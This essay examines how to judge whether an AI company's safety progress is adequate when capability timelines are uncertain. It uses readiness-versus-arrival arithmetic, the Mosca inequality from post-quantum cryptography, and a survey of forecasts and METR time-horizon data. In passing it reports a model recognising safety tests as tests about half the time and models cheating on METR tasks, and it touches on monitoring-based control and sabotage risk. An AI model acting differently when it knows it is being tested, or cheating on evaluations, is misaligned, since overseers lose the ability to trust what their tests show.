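# How to judge whether an AI company's safety progress is adequate when the speed of capability progress is uncertain

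## What does it mean to call a company's safety progress adequate?

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models and do much of the work of keeping them from causing severe harm. The steps a company takes to prevent such harm are its safety measures. Security protects the models against theft and sabotage. Safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, for example to build a biological weapon. Alignment work is meant to produce models that do no harm of their own accord. Monitoring covers what models and staff do inside the company, and governance covers internal rules, published reports and outside checks on the company's decisions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals with target dates, uses much the same headings (security, safeguards, alignment and policy) and treats monitoring as a goal that cuts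 across them.

Well-informed people disagree about whether such a programme is good enough, and they may disagree only because they expect AI capabilities to advance at different speeds. For example, one goal on Anthropic's list is a broad hardening of its internal systems against theft and tampering, with a target date of July 1, 2027. Suppose two readers both believe that Anthropic will meet the date, that the hardening will work, and that it must be in place before automated AI research arrives, meaning AI systems that do all or nearly all of the work of an AI company's researchers and engineers. The first reader expects this in the spring of 2027 and calls the programme inadequate. The second expects it some time after 2032 and sees more than five years to spare. Because they differ only on when automated AI research will arrive, no further fact about Anthropic's security would settle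 their disagreement.

The first reader can cite Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, may be less than a year away. The second reader can cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on guidance from over 100 experts. In that report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February 2026 that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. Evidence since then has favoured the faster course but has not ruled out the others.

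### Four meanings of good progress

When people say that a company is making good progress on safety, they may mean that it does more than it did last year, more than its rivals do, enough for the models it has today, or enough for the models it will have later. Listeners often mistake one of these claims for another.

The easiest comparison is with last year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, includes changes since the previous winter. Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, only Meta improved, from D to D+. Four fell, including OpenAI, which went from C+ to C. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth but still received an F for existential safety, the category in which the reviewers discuss loss of control over AI. A company that starts from very little can improve for years before it has done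 enough. A company's grade can also fall only because the graders have come to expect more.

Comparing a company with its rivals has the same weakness, because a company can rank first even when every company falls short. In the index, Anthropic ranked first overall with a C+ and led five of the six categories, but its grade for existential safety was D+.

There is still a serious argument for caring about rank. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that a company with visibly responsible practices attracts recruits and customers, which leads competitors to copy the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that the copying happens but objects that Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate". Both can be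 right about the facts, because if every company copies a leader that has done too little, the industry improves but still falls short of what it needs.

The third meaning, enough for today's models, sets an absolute standard. In February 2026 Anthropic stated that its alignment tests and monitoring were enough to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models was very low, though not negligible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested a similar claim when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In May it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, a survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A poorly supported conclusion may still be true, and when METR reviewed the next report, in its *Review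 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low.

Today's models are hard to judge, but because they already exist, a judge with enough access and good enough tests could settle the matter without predicting when any new capability will appear. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognised safety tests as tests about half the time, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe. Today's models also include some that the public doesn't know about. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026.

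Only the fourth meaning, that safety progress is enough for future models, requires a forecast. Anthropic writes that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel went further and left open whether today's safeguards will work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. In its review of the August risk report, METR gives both kinds of verdict in one sentence, saying that the risk was low and that it was plausible the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

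A programme can pass on the first three counts and fail on the fourth, as the example of a town building a flood wall shows. The town added half a metre to its wall last year and a metre this year. The wall is now three metres high, higher than that of any other town on the river, and this year's high water reached two metres. Engineers agree that a five-metre crest will come one day, and at a metre a year the wall will reach that height in two years. The same pace of building will keep the town dry if the crest comes in ten years, but the town will flood if it comes next spring.

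Unlike the town, which does not make the river rise, an AI company builds the capabilities as well as the defences. On this basis, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. A company can therefore partly choose when the flood comes, although its rivals also affect the timing.

### Standard, readiness and arrival

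A forward-looking verdict takes three inputs: what must be ready, when it will be ready, and when the company will need it.

The standard for adequacy is which safety measures must be ready, and by when. Companies usually tie it to a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which they consider stronger safety measures necessary. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological or chemical weapons, at which point a developer would tighten its security and its controls on use. A promise of this form is called an if-then commitment. Anthropic sets its threshold for automated research at the point where AI speeds up its work enough to make two years of progress in one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring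 everything that happens in its AI development.

There is no agreed standard for adequate safety progress. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI companies' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. They add that there is no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. People may therefore disagree about whether progress is adequate for reasons unrelated to timelines. For example, Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, while Mowshowitz doubts that careful operation plus moderate caution will be enough to do so. Moving the expected date of automated research by five years would not settle their disagreement.

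The second input is the readiness date, when the measures the standard calls for are in place and working. It depends on lead time, which is how long a measure takes to build once the company decides to start. Lead times are also estimates, and they change. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could feasibly work on isolated networks within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might appear. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and planned to run some systems in isolation soon.

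The third input is the arrival date, when a model crosses the threshold. Nobody knows it in advance, and it can remain in dispute afterwards. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold falls within that range. METR attributes most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI.

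Simple arithmetic connects the dates:

readiness date = starting date + lead time

margin = arrival date − readiness date

A positive margin means that the measure is on time. If the standard calls for several measures, the slowest of them sets the readiness date. The latest a company can start a measure is the arrival date minus the lead time. Suppose that a security project takes 18 months and the company has not started it. If automated AI research arrives in March 2027, the company is already late, because work should have begun by September 2025. If it arrives in January 2033, the company can wait until July 2031.

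The two readers can still agree on a conditional judgement about whether the measures will be enough if the capability arrives by a given date. Both would accept that Anthropic's hardening comes too late if automated AI research arrives before July 2027, and in time if it arrives afterwards. To call the progress simply "adequate" or "inadequate", they must also say how likely each date is.

### Who judges, and what they can see

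AI companies know the most about the safety of their own systems. Bengio and colleagues list what a developer knows and others often do not: the data it trained on, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of its internal tests. Companies still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026. They also have the most to lose if their safety progress is judged inadequate, because they can lose customers when a release is delayed.

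Employees also have some of this information. Anthropic, for example, gives the unredacted version of its roadmap to all full-time staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, warns of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Their warning carries weight as testimony about the industry's direction, but it is not an assessment of any one company's safety measures. Staff impressions of speed also need careful interpretation. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, while METR estimated a factor of about two for the progress of the models themselves. These figures measure different things, and only METR's estimate bears directly on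 an arrival date.

What outside evaluators see depends on the terms that the company grants. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing. METR's researchers had much more evidence for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, and they had 11 weeks. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other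 developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic has since begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

Governments can compel disclosure where a law lets them, as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 do in some cases. But major legislation typically takes years, as Bengio and colleagues point out, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month. A government that waits for firm evidence of an approaching threshold may not have time to legislate, and one that acts early may lock in rules that do not work.

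The public relies on what the others publish. The grades in the *AI Safety Index* rest largely on public material, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but that view concerns arrival and doesn't address what the companies will have ready. Outsiders lack some information about both dates. Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap, which bears on readiness, to avoid informing attackers about its current protections. It also redacted METR's evidence on what drives the speed-up, which bears on arrival.

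## How does the verdict change with the speed of capability progress?

Because it is uncertain both when a capability will arrive and when the safety measures for it will be ready, a judge can only estimate how likely the measures are to come too late. The estimate shows how much the verdict depends on a forecast of AI progress.

### The chance of being late

Let C be the arrival date and S the readiness date. The measures are late if S falls after C. To estimate the chance of that, divide the future into scenarios for C that do not overlap and that cover every possibility. For each scenario, multiply its probability by the probability that the measures will not be ready by then, and add up the results:

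P(late) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(not ready by then)

The scenario weights are claims about the speed of AI progress, separate from the readiness figures, which are claims about the company. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a similar separation. It examines what would follow if fully automated AI research arrived by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each scenario is.

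In an invented example, a company is preparing for automated AI research. Everyone who has studied its plans agrees that it has a 20% chance of being ready if automated AI research arrives in early 2027, a 70% chance if it arrives in mid-2029 and a 95% chance if it arrives in 2033. Three readers, Anna, Ben and Maria, differ only in how likely they think each date is.

| The threshold comes in | Chance of not being ready | Anna's weight | Ben's weight | Maria's weight |
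|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 80% | 25% | 60% | 5% |
| Mid-2029 | 30% | 45% | 30% | 35% |
| 2033 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| **Chance of being late** | | **35%** | **57.5%** | **17.5%** |

Anna's figure, for example, is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.35. If all three readers accept at most a 25% chance of being late, Anna and Ben must call the programme inadequate and Maria must call it adequate, even though they agree on every fact about the company.

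If the company is late, it runs a highly capable model for a time without the protections it should have. That time may pass without harm, so the chance that being late leads to disaster is lower than the 35% chance of being late.

### The break-even probability

Readers who disagree about forecasts may not need to settle the disagreement. It is enough to know how probable the early-2027 scenario must be before the verdict changes. Call its probability p, and suppose that the rest is split 60:40 between mid-2029 and 2033, as Anna splits it. If the threshold does not come in early 2027, the chance of being late is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. If it does, the chance is 0.80. Together:

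P(late) = 0.80p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.60p

A reader who tolerates a 25% chance of being late sets this equal to 0.25 and finds p = 0.05 / 0.60, or about 8%. This is the break-even probability, above which the programme is inadequate. Although Anna puts early 2027 at 25% and Ben puts it at 60%, both estimates are far above 8%, so both judge the programme inadequate.

In general, let T be the chance of being late that the reader tolerates, F the chance of being late in the fast scenario and R the chance of being late in the rest. Then:

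break-even probability = (T − R) / (F − R)

The programme fails if T is below R and passes if T is above F, whatever the probability of the fast scenario. The verdict depends heavily on T, and people dispute how much risk of lateness a company should accept. With a tolerance of 35%, the break-even probability in the example rises from 8% to 25%.

The verdict depends just as heavily on the company's readiness in the slower scenarios. If the chance of being ready by mid-2029 is 50% instead of 70%, R is 32%, and a reader with a 25% tolerance must reject the programme even if an early-2027 arrival is impossible. If the chance is 90%, R is 8% and the break-even probability is about 24%. People who think they disagree about aggressive forecasts may therefore make more progress by checking what the company will have ready in 2029.

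### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key cryptography that secures most communication on the internet. Nobody knows when one will exist, and replacing the vulnerable cryptography takes years. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must switch to quantum-resistant methods before one is built, and earlier if their data has to stay secret for a long time.

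CryptoExperts (2016) states the rule in workshop slides that credit a 2013 workshop paper by Mosca. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years migration takes and z the years until the quantum computer exists. If x + y > z, "then worry". The secrecy period matters because a spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when the machine arrives. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 5 years and the machine arrives in 12. Migration ends seven years before the machine arrives, but records sent in the last three years of migration will become readable before their 10 years are up.

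The slides also highlight the case y > z, in which the machine arrives before migration ends and systems that rely on the old cryptography collapse. This case matches S falling after C more closely, because it compares only lead time and arrival. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* makes the same distinction: encryption is at risk today because traffic can be recorded now and decrypted later, while digital signatures, which prove that a message or a software update is genuine, are at risk only once the machine exists. Most AI safety measures resemble signatures. Security against theft is a partial exception, because a thief who copies a model still has it after the company has hardened its systems.

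In the spring of 2026, a shorter timeline changed one engineer's verdict on the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) describes a draft article in which he advised engineers to deploy quantum-resistant key exchange at once but to take their time adapting protocols to the new, much larger signatures. Then new research cut the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break current cryptography, and Google set itself a deadline of 2029. The migration was no harder than before, but Valsorda no longer advised taking time over the signatures, because the work could not be done slowly if it had to end by 2029 instead of 2035.

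Other organisations work to later dates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Quantum Computing Threat to Encryption Is Closer Than Expected, Warns Google* gives 2033 for Microsoft and for the security systems of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and 2035 for organisations that follow the UK's cybersecurity centre. A migration that finishes in 2032 would meet all these deadlines but miss Google's. Long migrations also need intermediate deadlines. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the NSA still described code-breaking quantum computers as future machines, but new acquisitions for US national security systems faced a deadline of January 1, 2027.

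Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, calls Mosca's inequality "a binary rule on a point estimate", meaning it turns one guessed date into a yes or a no. The 26 experts surveyed by Mosca and Piani in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* gave probabilities rather than one date, putting the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. Under *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, an organisation should migrate once the probability of arrival passes a threshold. This rule reduces to Mosca's inequality when the arrival date is certain.

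*GAUGE* also runs the calculation backwards, from a deadline to the risk it implies. Suppose everyone works to a 2035 deadline, with a migration window of three years. Data that must stay secret for 5 years is exposed if the machine comes by about 2043, and data that must stay secret for 30 years is exposed if it comes by about 2068. On the arrival estimates *GAUGE* uses, the deadline implies a tolerated risk of about 18% for the 5-year secrets and about 83% for the 30-year ones. By the same reasoning, if an AI company thought Anna's weights were right and still called the programme in the example adequate, it would be implicitly accepting a 35% chance of being late.

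Valsorda tolerates far less risk. He argues that it doesn't matter if such a machine probably won't be built in our lifetimes, because a non-expert cannot conclude from what the experts are saying that the chance of one by 2030 is under 1%. With a 1% tolerance, the invented programme fails under every forecast, since even if the machine arrives in 2033, there is a 5% chance that the programme won't be ready.

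### When faster AI also changes the safety work

The 20% chance of being ready in early 2027 may be wrong if the reader took it from a plan that assumes today's pace of work. AI that speeds up capability research may also speed up safety research and security engineering, which would move S earlier along with C. The size of this effect is an empirical question. If, for example, the chance of being ready in early 2027 rises from 20% to 40%, the chance of being late becomes 0.20 + 0.40p and the break-even probability rises from about 8% to 12.5%. Anna's chance of being late falls from 35% to 30%, which is still more than she accepts.

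The link between C and S can also work against the company. Forethought expects an early arrival to go with a faster takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating research to far exceeding human ability. Institutions would then have less warning and little time to use AI systems for safety work. If the chance of being ready in early 2027 is 10% instead of 20%, the break-even probability falls to about 7%. The change is small because the programme was already unlikely to be ready.

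Even if the arrival date were known exactly, it could still be unclear whether safety work would finish in time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, where the productivity of safety research is unknown. The numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, not from measurements. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as a proposed safety rule allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take about 17 months if the company devoted all its computing power to safety research.

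Development takes 18 months at full speed, and Gan allows 12 more before a rival could catch up, so the company has 30 months in all. The safety work fits within that time, though the company must also leave some computing power for development. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the work takes about 34 months and no longer fits. It could fit only if productivity is at least 57% of the assumed value, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

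### How late, and with how much missing

P(late) counts a delay of one month the same as a delay of two years. Gan's model can distinguish them because it treats catastrophe as a hazard, a chance per month that adds up over time. A total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). If running without the right safety measures carries a hazard of 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe is about 1% for a one-month delay and 21% for a two-year delay. The danger may also grow during the delay. Gan separates the monthly risk of operating a model from the risk of each step to a stronger one, and a company that keeps improving its models while it is late takes on both.

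Counting how many months late the measures are, rather than only whether they are late, gives more weight to the early scenario. Suppose, in the invented example, that measures that miss their date are 24 months late if the threshold comes in early 2027, 12 months late if it comes in mid-2029 and 6 months late if it comes in 2033. On Anna's weights, the expected delay is 4.8 + 1.6 + 0.1, or about six and a half months. The early 2027 scenario accounts for 57% of the chance of being late but 74% of the expected delay.

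Shaw measures lateness by the financial loss that each further year of delay commits an organisation to. Shaw applied the method to a national identity system, using inputs assumed from public documents. Registration records ranked first for protection, whereas a ranking by ordinary security risk had put them sixth. The records are assumed to need 50 years of secrecy, and each year's delay costs about $800,000 in future quantum risk, against $10,000 from ordinary breaches. Across the four systems Shaw examined, the arrival date of quantum computers, which gets most of the attention in such debates, explained only 3–17% of the uncertainty in the quantum risk, while the value of the data and how fast it is replaced explained 73–91%.

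A simpler remedy is to give a score instead of a yes or no. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a migration framework for wide-area networks, rates urgency from 0 to 5. A service scores 0 if it has five or more years to spare, 2.5 if it is at Mosca's boundary, and 5 if it is five or more years late. The framework repeats the rating for three scenarios, in which a quantum computer arrives in 5, 10 or 15 years, and describes these as planning scenarios, not predictions. A plan close to the boundary then gets a middling score, and moving the forecast by a month does not turn a pass into a failure.

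A company may also have only some of its measures ready when the threshold comes. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026), more than half of human traffic through Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, already uses quantum-resistant key agreement. The company aims to finish the rest, including authentication, by 2029. If a quantum computer able to break older encryption came in 2028, Cloudflare would fail a yes-or-no test, although much of its traffic would stay secret. Partial progress on authentication protects less, because an attacker can use any remote login key that the company has not replaced.

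AI safety measures differ in the same way. Monitoring half of a company's internal use of its models would catch some sabotage, but closing half the routes for copying a model may only send a thief to the other half. If partial measures removed half the risk in every late case, Anna's 35% chance of being late would carry about as much risk as a 17.5% chance of having no protection. She would then have to say whether her 25% limit applies to the chance of being late or to the equivalent chance of having no protection.

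### A standard that rises with speed

The example also assumes that the same measures are enough in every scenario, which may be wrong. Forethought argues that the most workable ways to prevent AI systems from taking over use weaker, trusted models to monitor and help train stronger ones. These methods work less well when capabilities jump quickly, and people have less time to react. A programme that is adequate for gradual progress in 2033 may therefore be inadequate for a sudden jump in 2027. If the chance of meeting the higher standard in early 2027 is only 5%, the break-even probability drops to just under 7%.

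If advanced AI arrives early, it is more likely to be built with today's methods, which may make it easier to train safely than AI built in some other way. Today's models learn from human text and so pick up a detailed understanding of human values. Forethought still concludes that the overall risk is probably lower if AI takes longer, though it presents this as a rough research note. A reader who offers a figure such as 20% for readiness should say which standard it refers to.

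### Where the parallel with cryptography fails

Quantum-resistant replacements for today's cryptography already exist, and the first became US standards in 2024. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) models the migration of Bitcoin and Ethereum to these methods and concludes that the danger is "delay, not difficulty". In its model, a migration that starts in 2026 finishes between 2029 and 2031, well before even an optimistic 2035 date for the quantum computer. The migration is at risk only if it starts around 2033 and the quantum computer arrives early.

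AI safety has both problems. A company can start early, spend heavily and still find that no known method makes a highly capable model safe, so the readiness date may never come. More time then helps less than the example assumes. If the chance of being ready in 2033 is 75% instead of 95%, the chance of being late is 28% even without an early-2027 arrival. A reader who tolerates at most a 25% chance of being late must then reject the programme whatever the forecast.

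An organisation replacing its encryption also cannot control when the quantum computer arrives, whereas an AI company has some control over C. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats the timing of superintelligence as a choice and includes safety progress in the calculation. If a company holds back a model until its safety measures are ready, its own C cannot come before its S, however fast the field moves, but its rivals may still cross the threshold unprepared. Waiting also has drawbacks. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today are considered.

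## How far apart are the aggressive and moderate forecasts?

An aggressive forecast puts automated AI research before the end of 2027, a moderate one between 2028 and 2032, and a slow one after 2032. Published forecasts for advanced AI range from early 2027 to about 2050. Some of that spread arises because the dates refer to different things, but even after accounting for this, the most aggressive and the slowest forecasters disagree by decades.

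### Who forecasts what

The best-known aggressive forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which AI research is automated, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

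In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had forecast a lesser milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, meaning each thought the milestone was as likely to come before that date as after it.

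The companies' own dates fall close to the line between aggressive and moderate. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, quote Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who predicted in January 2026 that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its successor. Anthropic has also said that very powerful AI could come as soon as early 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fist and Khan also cite a simple METR model in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

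Larger panels give later dates, though for broader milestones. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, asks about both a weak and a full form of general AI.

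| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median or range | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2026 | Very powerful AI | As soon as early 2027 | Earliest date, not a median |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI autonomously builds its successor | 2027 to early 2028 | "May be" |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Automated researcher | March 2028 | A target |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear whether a slowdown was allowed for |
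| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
| METR model | Cited in 2026 | Over 99% of AI research tasks automated | By 2032 | Past trends continue |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None stated |
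| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | General progress up to 2030 | Slower, steady or much faster | No single date |

### How much of the spread is real disagreement

Forecast dates can differ by years just because they refer to different events. Metaculus forecasts from the same month put the full form of general AI four years after the weak form. Someone could also expect automated AI research in 2030 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction, because AI could take over AI research long before it outperforms good lawyers and accountants. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates therefore do not show whether its panel's forecast for automated research would be moderate or slow.

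Comparing forecasts also requires knowing what kind of date each one gives. "As soon as early 2027" is the early end of a range, and a company's target may be a date it hopes for but doesn't expect to meet. The most likely year can also differ from the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely year but that their medians were later. For example, someone who gives 25% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and 45% to later years has 2027 as the most likely year and 2029 as the median.

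Several of the dates are earlier because of the assumptions behind the forecasts. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians assume that AGI arrives by 2100, which its panel considered 80% likely. Under that assumption, the experts gave even odds of arrival by 2050. Without it, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, so the median would be later than 2050.

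After these adjustments, forecasts of the same event are sometimes close. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down. Lifland's group puts the 2027 chance above 50%, but a company would need much the same plan under either view.

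The gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much harder to explain. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI, since it has to beat the best experts and not just good professionals. Yet the AI Futures Project puts the chance that it arrives before 2028 at 35–65%, while the panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel answered before METR's November report on Anthropic and did not assume the fastest feasible progress, but these differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of more than two decades.

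Forecasters who share a model can also disagree. Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder earlier than Lifland did, which the AI Futures Project explained partly by differences in the numbers the two men entered into the model. Outside the model, they probably differed most in their intuitions about how soon progress in coding agents would lead to full automation.

By November the group had largely converged. According to Mowshowitz, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest reason was METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues ran several extrapolations, whose central dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so they are not independent confirmations. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, about 1.3 times, most of the group's dates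 are probably too early.

### METR's time horizon and what it implies

Many forecasts of AI research start from a measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

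A horizon of eight hours refers to tasks that take people eight hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't show that a model can do a professional's day of work, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project.

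The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, at a rate that depends on the period chosen. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days, or about seven months, over the whole period since 2019, at 131 days since 2023 and at 89 days since 2024. If h is today's horizon, H the horizon of interest and d the doubling time, then:

time until H = d × log₂(H / h)

In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, and going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. Counting from mid-March 2026:

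| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 89 days | 3.4 | January 2027 |
| 16 hours | 4 months | 3.4 | End of April 2027 |
| 16 hours | 7 months | 3.4 | March 2028 |
| 8.5 hours | 4 months | 4.3 | August 2027 |
| 55 hours | 4 months | 1.6 | September 2026 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by 14 months, and uncertainty about the starting point moves it by 11. The date also depends on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarises METR's data, gives the same model a horizon of only 3.1 hours at 80% success. A working month is 5.8 doublings from there, which would be reached in February 2028 if each doubling takes four months. The one-month mark is only illustrative, because nobody has established that AI research becomes automated at that horizon or any other.

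METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used, and only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Cheating by models makes the longest horizons even harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The last figure is past the one-month mark, but METR doesn't consider any of the three robust.

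The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that equals about five months of growth.

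Past doublings may also be a poor guide to future ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Models passed through the easier range during the years METR uses to calculate its faster rates, so those rates may be too high for longer tasks.

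Forecasters also disagree about how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one year at 80% success. At his doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast date about six months earlier. Partly because this requirement is uncertain, the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version of this method, uplift minus one grows exponentially.

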